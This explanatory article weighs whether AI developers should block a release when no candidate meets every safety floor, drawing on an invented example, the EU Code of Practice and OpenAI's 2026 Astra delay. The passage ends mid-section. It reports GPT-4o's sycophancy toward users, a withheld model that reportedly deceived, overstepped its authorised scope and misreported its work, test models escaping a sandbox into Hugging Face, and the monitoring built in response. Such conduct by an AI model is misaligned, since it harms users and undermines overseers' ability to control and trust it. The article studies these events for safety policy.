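# Whether to block an AI model release when no candidate meets every safety floor

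## How a developer ends up with no model that passes

A safety floor is a minimum standard that an AI model must meet before its developer releases it, however good the model is in other ways. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, test new versions against these floors. A floor is often a cap on an error rate, such as complying with at most 2 in 100 harmful requests. A developer with several floors may find that every *candidate* (a finished version it could release) misses at least one, and that the *incumbent* (the model its customers already use) misses some as well. It then has to decide whether to release nothing, release the candidate that falls short least, stay with the current model, or reconsider whether the floors made sense.

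With safety floors, a developer sets a cap cᵢ for each error rate eᵢ and may release a model m only if eᵢ(m) ≤ cᵢ for every i. A model that slightly exceeds one cap is ruled out, even if it is far below all the others. Every model may be ruled out, because nothing guarantees that any model meets all the caps. If the developer instead released the model with the lowest weighted sum of error rates, a low rate could offset a high one, and some model would always qualify. Floors are *jointly infeasible* when no available model meets them all, even if each floor has some model that meets it.

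A developer can apply the safety floors first and then pick the most useful model among those that pass. OpenAI describes the training of its GPT-5 models in roughly this way, as making answers as helpful as possible within the constraints of its safety policy. But that is a training objective, and a model trained to respect a constraint can still break it in tests of the finished model. The release decision starts from those test results.

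### What happens in a release review

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks that a candidate for ChatGPT went through at the time. Staff ran it on fixed sets of questions covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Experienced model designers talked to it at length, in what OpenAI informally called vibe checks. The company also ran safety evaluations and, for the most capable models, red teaming, in which people inside and outside the company try to provoke dangerous behaviour. Once a candidate looked good, OpenAI gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons and usage.

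OpenAI called its safety evaluations "blocking", and these mostly covered direct harms by a malicious user. It also measured hallucination (confidently inventing facts) and deception, but mainly to track progress. So a company can measure a fault carefully, and care about it, without setting a floor for it.

Much of what OpenAI publishes about a new model compares it with older ones. A comparison alone doesn't show whether a model is good enough, and the result can depend on which older version is used. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that GPT-5.1 Instant, a chat model from November 2025, beats the August version of its predecessor on every test of disallowed content. Against the October version, it does slightly worse on sexual content, violent content, mental health and emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy attachment to the chatbot.

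The scores themselves also need checking. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 on a test of hateful content, where 1 is a perfect score, while its predecessor scored 0.943. OpenAI traced the drop to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow. With a floor of 0.9, GPT-5.5 would have failed because of these permitted translations.

The clearest result a comparison can give is a *Pareto improvement*, in which nothing measured gets worse and at least one thing gets better. OpenAI reported one for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, which handled harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and refused fewer harmless ones. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports a drop in monitorability, which is roughly how well an overseer can catch misbehaviour by reading the model's written reasoning, so the improvement is no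 longer a Pareto one if monitorability is included among the measures.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI described its review process because the process had just failed to stop a bad update to GPT-4o in April 2025. ChatGPT users had had the model since May 2024, and OpenAI periodically updated its personality and helpfulness. The April update made it sycophantic, or excessively agreeable. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first, shorter statement on the update.

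No single change seems to have caused the sycophancy. The update combined several candidate improvements, meant in part to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. The problem most likely arose in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which the model writes answers, reward signals rate them, and the developer adjusts the model to make highly rated answers more common. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one, and OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Another cause may have been the system message, the standing instructions that a developer puts before each conversation. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes an OpenAI model designer, Aidan McLaughlin,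 who blamed its unintended effects.

OpenAI's fixed tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they worried more about tone and style, and nobody flagged sycophancy by name. The deployment process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between the good results and a few testers' unease. It went with the results, a decision it later called wrong. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post on the OpenAI text of the same name, argues that OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the metrics over the testers' vibe checks.

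OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. Late on Sunday night, it changed the system prompt to reduce the worst of the behaviour. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then pledged to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as launch-blocking concerns, and to block launches based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals even when A/B tests looked good. In effect, this would turn concerns it had only monitored into floors, some without a numeric threshold.

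The company didn't say what it would do if every available version had such a problem. The question didn't come up in April, because an earlier GPT-4o that the company considered more balanced was available. The candidate also hadn't failed a floor, because no floor covered its problem. The episode is therefore not an example of floors that can't all be met at once, but it matters here because the natural response to such a failure is to add floors, and each added floor makes it more likely that no model passes.

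A developer can set each safety floor at a level that looks easy and still end up with a set that is hard to meet. As a rough illustration, if a candidate has a 90% chance of meeting any given floor and the results are independent, it meets all of ten floors about 35% of the time. A developer with three such candidates, also independent, ends up with no passing model about 28% of the time. With twenty floors, that rises to about 68%. Real results aren't independent. A model that does well on one safety test may well do well on a related one, which raises its chance of meeting every floor. But candidates from the same developer share data and methods and so tend to fail together, which raises the chance that none passes.

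### An invented example

The following case and its numbers are made up. A developer has three floors. Harmful compliance, the share of harmful requests that the model helps with, may be at most 2%. Wrongful refusal, the share of harmless requests that it turns down, may be at most 5%. The model may agree with at most 10% of the false claims that users put to it, which is a crude test for the sort of sycophancy that OpenAI missed. The developer has three candidates, A, B and C, and an incumbent.

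| Model | Harmful compliance (cap 2%) | Wrongful refusal (cap 5%) | Agreement with false claims (cap 10%) | Floors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 1% | **8%** | 7% | wrongful refusal |
| Candidate B | **3%** | 4% | 8% | harmful compliance |
| Candidate C | 1.5% | 4.5% | **14%** | agreement with false claims |
| Incumbent | **3%** | **6%** | 9% | harmful compliance, wrongful refusal |

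Wrongful refusal counts as a safety matter because a model can get an excellent harm score by refusing to answer. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), a comparison of eight model releases, the Claude models had low harmfulness scores partly because they refused so often, and a refusal counted as the least harmful kind of answer. Without a cap on refusals, a developer could meet the harm floor with a model that is no use to anyone, including people who ask about medicines or self-harm because they need help.

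Each candidate misses exactly one floor, and each misses a different one. A exceeds the cap on refusal by 3 percentage points, B exceeds the cap on harm by 1, and C falls short of the floor on agreement by 4. For any two floors, there is a candidate that meets both, but no candidate meets all three. Which shortfall counts as the least bad depends on the ranking rule.

Candidate B is a Pareto improvement on the incumbent but still does not meet every safety floor. It has the same rate of harmful compliance (3%), fewer wrongful refusals (4% against 6%) and less agreement with false claims (8% against 9%). A and C are not Pareto improvements, because A refuses more harmless requests than the incumbent and C agrees with far more false claims.

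The example treats the percentages as exact, but real test results are estimates. If B's 3% came from 1,000 test requests, the 95% confidence interval would be about 1.9% to 4.1%, so the developer couldn't quite rule out that B meets the 2% cap, though it could with 10,000 requests.

### Three senses of infeasible

"No model meets the floors" can mean three things, and people who argue about release decisions often seem to have different ones in mind.

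The weakest claim is that no *current candidate* passes, which is a fact about what the developer has finished by a certain date. The table supports only this claim. A fourth candidate next month might have A's harm rate and B's refusal rate and resistance to false claims, and so pass every floor. But the developer can't assume that merging whatever made A, B and C good at different things will produce such a candidate, as the April update showed when it merged individually promising changes.

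A stronger claim is that no *current method* yields a passing model. In that case, training more candidates with existing techniques would only replace one failure with another, such as refusals with harm or flattery. OpenAI may have met something like this in September 2026, when it decided not to release a model named GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, the model reportedly showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the press that the model fell short on staying within its authorised scope and on how it reported its work to the user. But it was less lazy than earlier models, and Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model in scope and having it persist when a task gets difficult,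 as CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports. One failed candidate isn't enough to tell whether this trade-off comes from OpenAI's training method, in which case another run would only change the balance between scope and persistence, or from that one model, in which case the next might pass.

Evidence from many models helps a little more, at least for the first two floors in the example. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) measured wrongful refusal and harmful compliance in 21 language models and found almost no correlation between them (r = −0.032, p = 0.89). If refusing more harmful requests simply meant refusing more harmless ones, the correlation should be clearly negative. Some models do badly on both measures. Airavata, for example, refused 40.70% of harmless requests and complied with 11.70% of harmful ones.

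That is encouraging for anyone who wants to meet both floors, but only weakly, because bad models that fail both tests pull the correlation towards zero whatever happens among the good ones. A developer choosing a release cares about the good models, and a trade-off could well persist among them. The audit found a set of models that no other model beat on both measures, and moving from one of these to another improves one measure and worsens the other. Llama-3-8B, an openly downloadable model from Meta, complied with only 0.30% of harmful requests but refused 11.12% of harmless ones, so under the caps in the example it would fail the same way candidate A does.

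A pair of floors that a developer can't meet with one training method may also be within reach of the next. Older OpenAI models learned either to answer or to refuse. For GPT-5, the company switched to "safe completions", a method that trains the model on whether its answer is safe rather than whether the request is good or bad. The model can then answer a question about a pathogen in general terms and leave out the dangerous detail. OpenAI reports that this improved safety over o3, which was trained on refusals, most of all on questions with both harmless and harmful uses. But a developer who has to decide this week doesn't know when the next method will arrive.

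No model could ever meet floors that contradict each other in principle, but the three in the example don't. A model could refuse every harmful request, answer every harmless one and never agree with a falsehood, and it would meet all three. The tests can still introduce a contradiction. Suppose one team writes 1,000 harmful requests, another writes 1,000 harmless ones, and some questions about computer security end up on both lists. A model that must either answer or refuse makes an error on each shared question. The caps allow 20 errors on the harmful list and 50 on the harmless one, or 70 in all, so with 71 shared questions no such model can pass, however much it is trained. Someone would have to fix the lists or let a careful partial answer count as correct on both.

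Whether the developer should wait depends on why every candidate failed. If the problem is only with the current candidates, the wait should be short. If current methods can't produce a model that passes, it may take years, and if the floors contradict each other, waiting is pointless. Unfortunately, the developer sees the same table of results in all three cases.

### What the developer can do

The developer in the example can block the release of A, B and C until some candidate meets every floor, or it can ship one of them anyway. It can keep the incumbent or, since the incumbent fails too, withdraw it. It can also revise a floor, and changing one is enough for any candidate to pass. A would pass with a refusal cap of 8%, B with a harm cap of 3%, and C with a cap of 14% on agreement with false claims.

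The developer can also limit who gets the model. If only vetted customers could use B, its rate of harmful compliance would still be 3%, but presumably few of them would make harmful requests, so less harm would follow. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) estimates the expected harm from cyberattacks involving the most advanced models under different release conditions. As of June 2026, the estimate for public access was above the paper's acceptable range, and the estimate for use inside the developer's own company was clearly below it. Access for trusted outside customers could be acceptable, but only if independent audits showed that identity checks, monitoring and other safeguards worked well enough. The estimates rest on assumed probabilities that the paper recommends replacing with better data, so the ranking of the release conditions is more trustworthy than the exact estimates.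 OpenAI already restricts access in this way to some extent. According to the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, a model from November 2026, the version that refuses fewer cybersecurity requests is reserved for a small, separately approved group (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

A developer can combine these options by blocking the general release, giving B to a few customers and rewriting the tests in the meantime. But if it blocks the candidates without also withdrawing the incumbent, its users still have a model that fails. In the example, the deployed model would go on helping with 30 of every 1,000 harmful requests, the same number as B, and refusing 60 of every 1,000 harmless ones, compared with 40 for B. The developer would then have blocked B for a fault that the deployed model has to the same degree, so anyone who defends the block needs a reason beyond the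 comparison of those two models.

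## The case for blocking until every floor is met

The case for blocking candidate B rests on what happens at later releases and on who bears the risk if the tests are wrong.

### Why a floor should hold when it binds

A safety floor changes a decision only when the developer wants to ship a model that fails it. If the developer then sets the floor aside, it releases the same model it would have released without one. It preferred safer models, perhaps strongly, but had no minimum standard, and an outsider who had read about its 2% cap on harmful compliance would have learned nothing about what it was going to ship.

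This argument is strong against a developer that decides each case at launch. It is weaker against one that wrote down its exceptions beforehand, because a floor with narrow exceptions still rules out many releases. Even then, the week of a planned launch is a bad time to judge whether an exception applies, since the company has already spent the money and most of the people deciding want to ship.

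Defenders of blocking also put the burden of proof on the developer, because the developer chooses to expose other people to the model, knows it best, and can run more tests if the results are unclear. So they think a model should pass only if there is good evidence that it meets the floor, and that a lack of evidence that it fails isn't enough.

In the invented example, suppose the developer tests each model on 1,000 harmful requests and requires the whole 95% confidence interval to lie below the 2% cap. Candidate A, at 1%, passes because its interval ends at about 1.6%. Candidate C, at 1.5%, meets the cap in the table but fails this test because its interval extends to about 2.3%. If C's measured rate stayed at 1.5%, about 2,300 test requests would be enough for it to pass. For common faults, then, meeting the burden of proof takes a somewhat longer test. The burden is much harder to meet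 for catastrophes, because nobody can cause them just to measure their rate, so the developer has to argue from what the model can do.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on capabilities that could cause severe harm, takes this approach. It defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, and commits OpenAI to safeguards at each. It treats the results of any single round of capability tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding ways to get more out of a model.

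The case for blocking is strongest for the severe, hard-to-remedy harms that OpenAI's policy focuses on. A developer that blocks a model by mistake can release it later, but it can't undo an epidemic. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks a capability most closely only if, among other conditions, the harm would be immediate or there would be no feasible way to remedy it.

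That asymmetry is much smaller for everyday faults. OpenAI was able to roll back the sycophantic GPT-4o update, although some users may already have acted on the model's advice. Delay can also do permanent harm. While a developer holds back a model that is good at finding security flaws, attackers may exploit a flaw that a defender with the model would have fixed. So irreversibility is a strong reason to enforce a floor against help with biological weapons, but a weak reason to enforce a cap on wrongful refusals.

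Blocking also changes what people in the company work on. Say a release is worth $10 million a week, and nothing ships until harmful compliance is down to 2%. Reaching 2% a week earlier is then worth $10 million, so managers will move engineers and computing time to the problem. If the floor is only advisory, the same work brings in no extra revenue. This incentive depends on staff believing that the company will refuse to release a model that misses the floor. A team that expects a last-minute exception will spend its time preparing the case for it. The incentive also rewards any way of meeting the floor, so teams may improve a model's test results without making it safer.

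### Whether a developer can say that it could not comply

A developer can always obey its safety floors on release by releasing nothing. The floors apply only to the models it releases, so if it releases none, it violates none of them, however strict they are. A developer whose candidates all fail therefore cannot truthfully claim that it had no way to comply. Jointly infeasible floors only prevent it from releasing a model while complying.

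This assumes that the developer has no duty to release. It may have promised customers a new model by a certain date, or need to replace a model that has a serious security hole. It then can't fulfill both that duty and its duty to meet the floor. But it should say what the competing duty is, so that people can judge whether it outweighs the floor.

The set R also has to be empty. If the floors also apply to models in use, a developer that blocks A, B and C but keeps the incumbent running still violates two of them. It could comply by withdrawing the incumbent, though the people who rely on it would lose access. Withdrawal doesn't work if the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), because it can't recall downloaded copies. The developer then can't comply, but only because of an earlier release, which is a reason to be stricter before publishing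 weights.

The argument applies to any floor, even an unreasonable one. A developer could obey a cap of 0% on every error rate by never releasing anything, but that wouldn't make the cap reasonable. The option of not releasing a model means only that the developer can't claim compliance is impossible. To justify a release, the developer has to argue that the losses from compliance would be too great, and say what would be lost and by whom.

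### The rule in the EU Code of Practice

The European Union has written a rule of this kind into its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which gives developers a way to meet their obligations under its AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* covers "systemic risks", roughly, large-scale risks from the capabilities of the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting expected the chapter to apply to 5 to 15 companies.

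Under Measure 4.2 of the chapter, a company that has signed the Code may proceed with developing, marketing or using a model only if it has found the model's systemic risks acceptable. If it finds them unacceptable, or can foresee that they soon will be, it must make them acceptable before proceeding. It must keep the model off the market, restrict, withdraw or recall it as necessary. It must also add safety or security measures and then repeat the assessment, from identifying the risks to deciding whether they are acceptable.

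Two features of the rule bring it close to blocking until every floor is met. A signatory has to find *each* identified risk acceptable as well as the overall risk, so it can't offset a high biological risk with a low cyber risk. The rule also covers use, so a signatory can't comply by holding back a new model while it keeps running an old one with unacceptable risks. But candidate A's tendency to refuse harmless questions is presumably not a systemic risk, so the Code would let the developer release A.

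Under Measure 4.2, the company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. It has to justify them and add a safety margin, in case tests miss some of what a model can do or people get around its safeguards. Before it puts the model on the market, it must send the EU's AI Office a detailed argument that the risks are acceptable, along with the conditions under which that argument would no longer hold. An outsider can therefore check the company's reasoning, and since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to act on what it finds, including by recalling a model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Companies don't have to sign the Code and may show that they comply with the Act in another way. Those that sign get less paperwork and more legal certainty, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out.

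### OpenAI's delay of Astra

The best-documented case of a developer holding back its own work on safety grounds is OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra in the summer of 2026. In July, other OpenAI models under test escaped their sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain them, and broke into parts of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI immediately stopped running its most capable models on research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then let jobs resume one by one. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, which halted some of Astra's training.

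OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, reports that the company concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. A model is Critical if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI hadn't established that Astra could do either, but it acted because it could not rule out the possibility, as the burden of proof would require.

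OpenAI's policy for a Critical model goes beyond refusing a release. It requires the company to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. In practice, OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet its stricter security controls and let the rest continue. It also began to monitor Astra whenever the model carried out tasks on its own as an agent. Whether this satisfied the policy depends on whether the new controls already met a Critical standard, which OpenAI decided for itself.

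OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated August 18, describes the two-week pause in the past tense, so the pause had probably begun by August 4, before the finding about Astra. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many Astra jobs that it hadn't yet moved to more secure systems. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that work on products for customers continued.

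By then OpenAI required stronger sandboxes for any job that ran untrusted code, including code written by a model, and had cut off riskier jobs from the internet. In its new monitoring system, small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators that use more computing power. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts staff, who are expected to pause the job unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. That figure doesn't include the isolation work, for which the company gave no number, though it wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research".

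OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the large runs it had held back were, from September 1, for future versions of Astra, so the longest part of the pause didn't apply to the model it was about to release. *Path to Astra* also confirms that Astra was Critical and declares its safeguards sufficient, citing among other things tests in which the model stayed within its authorised scope. The release began on September 3, 27 days after OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical capability. According to the announcement quoted in Willison's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a limited set of organisations got Astra first, and paying ChatGPT users got it over the following days.

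The episode is good evidence that a leading developer can stop valuable work because of a safety threshold before anyone has shown that the model crosses it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that no such developer had previously committed to slowing its own model over cyber risk, and in February Anthropic had withdrawn an earlier pledge to pause training. The episode also gives some support to the idea that blocking moves effort to the failing floor. OpenAI gave safety and alignment research priority on the new secure systems. It also added a new floor, requiring Astra models to pass what its *Safety overview* (2026) calls a "blocking alignment evaluation process" before staff could use them. But the break-in at Hugging Face would have pushed OpenAI in the same direction, and there is no way to tell how much of the work came from the block.

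The Astra delay is much weaker evidence that a developer will keep blocking a release if a floor remains unmet. OpenAI needed less than four weeks to satisfy itself, and it had made clear from the start that it would eventually release Astra, as Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports. OpenAI had not announced a release date, so outsiders can't tell how long the release was delayed.

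OpenAI also judged its own compliance. It brought in outside testers, but its internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation on Astra's safeguards and its leadership made the decision. The safeguards had to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, a standard with no numerical threshold, so two honest reviewers could disagree about whether Astra met it. OpenAI had planned to update its framework before any model became Critical, but it was still rewriting the document in mid-August, when Astra was already under suspicion, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. The decision may still have been right, but the public learned only that OpenAI was satisfied, not that Astra had met a fixed floor.

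### Limited access as a partial block

OpenAI withheld Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions from most new users. It reserved them for a small group of testers and planned to extend them to verified defenders through an access tier called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI measured the difference on requests for a proof-of-concept exploit, which is working code that proves a flaw is dangerous. Astra completed 2.4% of these tasks with standard access and 92% with Daybreak Blue. On simulated attacks of the kind that companies order against their own systems, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%. Some requests remained restricted even with Daybreak Blue, where Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a broader set of advanced cyber requests.

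Anthropic had already tried both ways of narrowing a release, blocking most users and blocking certain uses for everyone. In April 2026, it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, for securing their software, citing the model's hacking ability. In June, it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

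Both are partial blocks, and they can make it possible to meet a misuse floor because the harm from misuse depends on who is asking. Suppose one in 1,000 requests from the general public is harmful. A million requests then include 1,000 harmful ones, and candidate B, with its 3% rate, helps with 30 of them. If only one in 100,000 requests from vetted customers is harmful, B gives a harmful answer about once in every three million requests. These shares are invented, and vetting is never perfect. OpenAI's list of threats includes attackers who take over a trusted user's account. But even poor vetting could greatly reduce the harm.

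A developer can count limited access towards its floor only if the floor is about harm in use. If the floor caps the test result, B fails it regardless of who its customers are. OpenAI's framework, which is about the risk of severe harm, explicitly accepts trusted access as one of the safeguards that can reduce that risk. A developer that wants to rely on limited access should therefore define its floors in terms of harm in use from the start. If it reinterprets them after a candidate has failed, it will appear to be making excuses, and may well be doing so.

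Limited access does little about a general fault such as sycophancy. Candidate C agrees with 14% of the false claims that users put to it, and vetting users doesn't change how often it agrees with them, because bankers, nurses and security researchers also hold false beliefs. Fewer people use the model, so the total harm is smaller, but the risk to each user is the same. Sending risky requests to another model doesn't help much either, because a false belief can turn up in a question about anything, and building a filter that reliably spots false beliefs would already solve most of the problem. A small first release may not reveal the fault, as OpenAI's A/B test of the sycophantic GPT-4o showed.

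The same limit applies to a model that takes harmful actions nobody asked for. OpenAI treated this as a separate danger in Astra because it can arise even when the customer is honest. The company trained the model to respect restrictions and monitored its work whenever it used tools, for both trusted and ordinary users.

Partial blocks also have drawbacks. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI acknowledged its limits on Astra would keep some agencies and businesses from legitimate work on their defences. Unlike a full block, though, a partial block still gives some defenders the tool and everyone else the rest of the model.

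### The objection from candidate B

Limited access doesn't settle what to do about candidate B, because everyone outside the vetted group still uses the incumbent. The block doesn't reduce the number of harmful answers these users get, and it leaves them with the worse model. The developer has to be able to explain to them why.

It could withdraw the incumbent as well. That would be consistent and would prevent harmful answers, but it would leave all users without the service because of one percentage point of harmful compliance and another of wrongful refusal. Withdrawal might be right for a risk of mass death, but it is hard to defend for the faults in the example.

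A better reply is that shipping B sets a bad precedent. If the developer ships B because B is no worse than the incumbent, the developer in effect raises its cap on harmful compliance from 2% to 3%, the rate of a model that failed the original cap. The next candidate can be justified the same way. As long as each one improves on something else, harmful compliance can stay at 3% indefinitely without anyone having to decide that 3% is acceptable.

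Safety could even get worse from one release to the next, because the tests are too noisy to detect small declines. With 1,000 test requests per model, a rise in the failure rate from 3% to 4.4% isn't statistically significant, and neither is a further rise from 4.4% to 6.2%. Two releases, each "not measurably worse" than the one before, could therefore double the failure rate, while a fixed cap of 2% would have blocked both. Developers do read their results this way. OpenAI reported that Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on hateful images, and that a smaller model, GPT-6 Sol, did slightly worse on extremism, and it noted that neither decline was statistically significant. That is a fair reading of a single comparison, and both declines may be chance, but it is dangerous as the only standard because small, real declines could add up over several releases.

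The EU Code partly guards against this. The European Commission lets a company argue that a new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, an older one, but the company must also show that the older model qualifies as a "safe reference model". An incumbent that itself fails the floor presumably wouldn't qualify, so the company couldn't use the comparison to argue for B.

The value of the reply from precedent depends on what the block achieves. Suppose a developer would take three months to produce a model that meets every floor if it blocked B, but twelve months if it released B, because it would no longer be under pressure. If it blocks B, users go without B's advantages for three months, then have nine months with a model that gives at least 10 fewer harmful answers per 1,000 harmful requests than B. Many people would accept that trade. But if the passing model takes twelve months either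 way, users lose a year of B's advantages, and the only benefit is to the developer's credibility.

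## The case for releasing the least-bad candidate

Supporters of releasing candidate B point out that if it is blocked, users will keep using the incumbent, and B is a Pareto improvement over it. Since users will have one model or the other, the developer should ask which does less harm. Testing B against a safety floor can't settle that, because the test compares B with a number rather than with the model people will use if B is blocked.

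The argument assumes that people would use B as they use the incumbent, but a better model attracts more use. If B received 1,500 harmful requests in a period when the incumbent would have received 1,000, and the rate of harmful answers stayed at 3%, B would give 45 harmful answers instead of 30. The release would then increase total harmful answers unless the extra requests would otherwise have gone to an equally bad model elsewhere. A more capable model may also do more damage each time it fails, which an error rate doesn't measure. The comparison is therefore less reliable the bigger the jump in ability.

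### Why "least bad" needs a ranking rule

B is at least as good as the incumbent on every measure, so the developer can prefer it without a ranking rule. Choosing among A, B and C requires such a rule, and different simple rules lead to different choices.

| Model | Total excess over the caps, in percentage points | Total excess as a share of the caps | Place under strict priority |
|---|---|---|---|
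| Candidate A | 3 | 60% | **1st** |
| Candidate B | **1** | 50% | 3rd |
| Candidate C | 4 | **40%** | 2nd |
| Incumbent | 2 | 70% | 4th |

Hardly anyone believes that a percentage point of wrongful refusal is exactly as bad as a percentage point of harmful compliance, but choosing B because it is only 1 point over its cap assumes this.

Dividing each excess by its cap favours C, which agrees with 14% of false claims where the cap allows 10%. This rule assumes that a stricter cap means a more serious harm, which is often reasonable. It also makes the ranking sensitive to the caps. If the developer tightened the cap on harmful compliance from 2% to 1%, C would miss that floor too and its total would rise to 90%, so A would become the least-bad candidate even though no model had changed. The rule can't be used with a cap of zero, because it would require dividing by zero.

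Strict priority ranks the models by harmful compliance, breaks ties by agreement with false claims, and breaks any remaining ties by refusals. A and C both meet the cap on harm, but only A also meets the cap on agreement, so A wins. The rule's weakness is that no number of refusals can outweigh any excess of harm. A model that refuses half of all harmless requests would rank above one that exceeds the harm cap by a hundredth of a point, a difference far too small for a test of 1,000 requests to detect.

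The developer could instead estimate what happens in use. If one in 1,000 requests is harmful, then over a million requests A would give 10 harmful answers and B 30, but A would refuse about 40,000 more harmless requests. Leaving aside A's small advantage on false claims, A is the better choice only if one harmful answer is worse than about 2,000 wrongful refusals. That question is at least about real consequences, although the result depends heavily on whether the harmful answer is a rude joke or working malware.

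A developer that picks its rule for choosing a candidate after seeing the results can justify whichever one it wants to sell. The claim that a model is the least bad is therefore much more credible if the developer wrote down the rule before running the tests.

### Floors with slack

Optimisation has a standard way of handling constraints that nothing can satisfy. The developer gives each floor i a *slack* sᵢ ≥ 0, an amount by which a model may exceed the cap, so that the condition eᵢ(m) ≤ cᵢ becomes eᵢ(m) ≤ cᵢ + sᵢ. It then chooses the model and the slacks that minimise the weighted sum

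w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ.

The smallest slack a model m needs on floor i is its shortfall, max(0, eᵢ(m) − cᵢ). A model that meets every floor has a penalty of zero, and the problem still has a solution if no model meets them all.

The weights determine which model wins. Setting them all to 1 counts every percentage point of excess equally, and setting each to 1/cᵢ gives the proportional rule. A huge weight on harm, a large one on false agreement and a small one on refusals give these failures strict priority in that order, at least for a short list of candidates. In the example, A beats B whenever a point of excess harm weighs more than three times as much as a point of excess refusal.

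Floors were meant to exclude this kind of trade-off. It is more limited here than in an ordinary weighted sum, because a model gets no credit for beating a cap. B couldn't make up for its excess harm by cutting wrongful refusals from 4% to zero. But a developer can still accept more excess harm in return for less excess refusal, and someone has to decide how much of one to trade for the other.

Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, train small language models with limits that can be relaxed by an amount called slack. In their safety task, the chance of a refusal must stay above one threshold for every harmful prompt and below another for every harmless one. The limits apply to each prompt separately because a model can meet a limit on average and still fail badly on rare or difficult requests. Some prompts make the limits too strict, so the method gives each prompt its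 own slack and adds a penalty of β times the average squared slack to the training objective. A small β permits larger violations and may improve performance on the main task. Raising β enforces the limits more strictly, and as it goes to infinity, the original hard limits return.

In a release decision, unlike in training, the candidates are already finished, so multiplying all the floors' weights by ten doesn't change the ranking of A, B and C. It changes only how they compare with offering no model, if the developer gives that option a fixed penalty. With high enough weights, every failing model scores worse than no model, so the developer releases nothing and withdraws the incumbent too. A strict floor is therefore the extreme case of a weighted one, and a developer can weight each floor differently. For example, it could give infinite weight to a floor against help with biological weapons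 and a finite weight to the cap on refusals. A candidate that failed the first could then never count as least bad, however well it did elsewhere.

Squaring the slacks, as Hounie and colleagues do, penalizes one large miss more than several small ones. A model that misses one floor by 4 points gets a penalty of 16, while a model that misses four floors by 1 point each gets a penalty of 4. Squaring can also change the ranking. A ranks above the incumbent under the proportional rule but below it under the squared one, because the incumbent's two misses are smaller. B ranks above the incumbent in every version with positive weights.

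### OpenAI's choice between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol

The main real-world example is OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, after a delay to strengthen its cyber safeguards. OpenAI had concluded that the safeguards satisfied its Preparedness Framework, and it did not describe Astra as failing a safety floor. But Astra was better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on many safety measures and worse on an important one, so OpenAI had to weigh the improvements against the regression.

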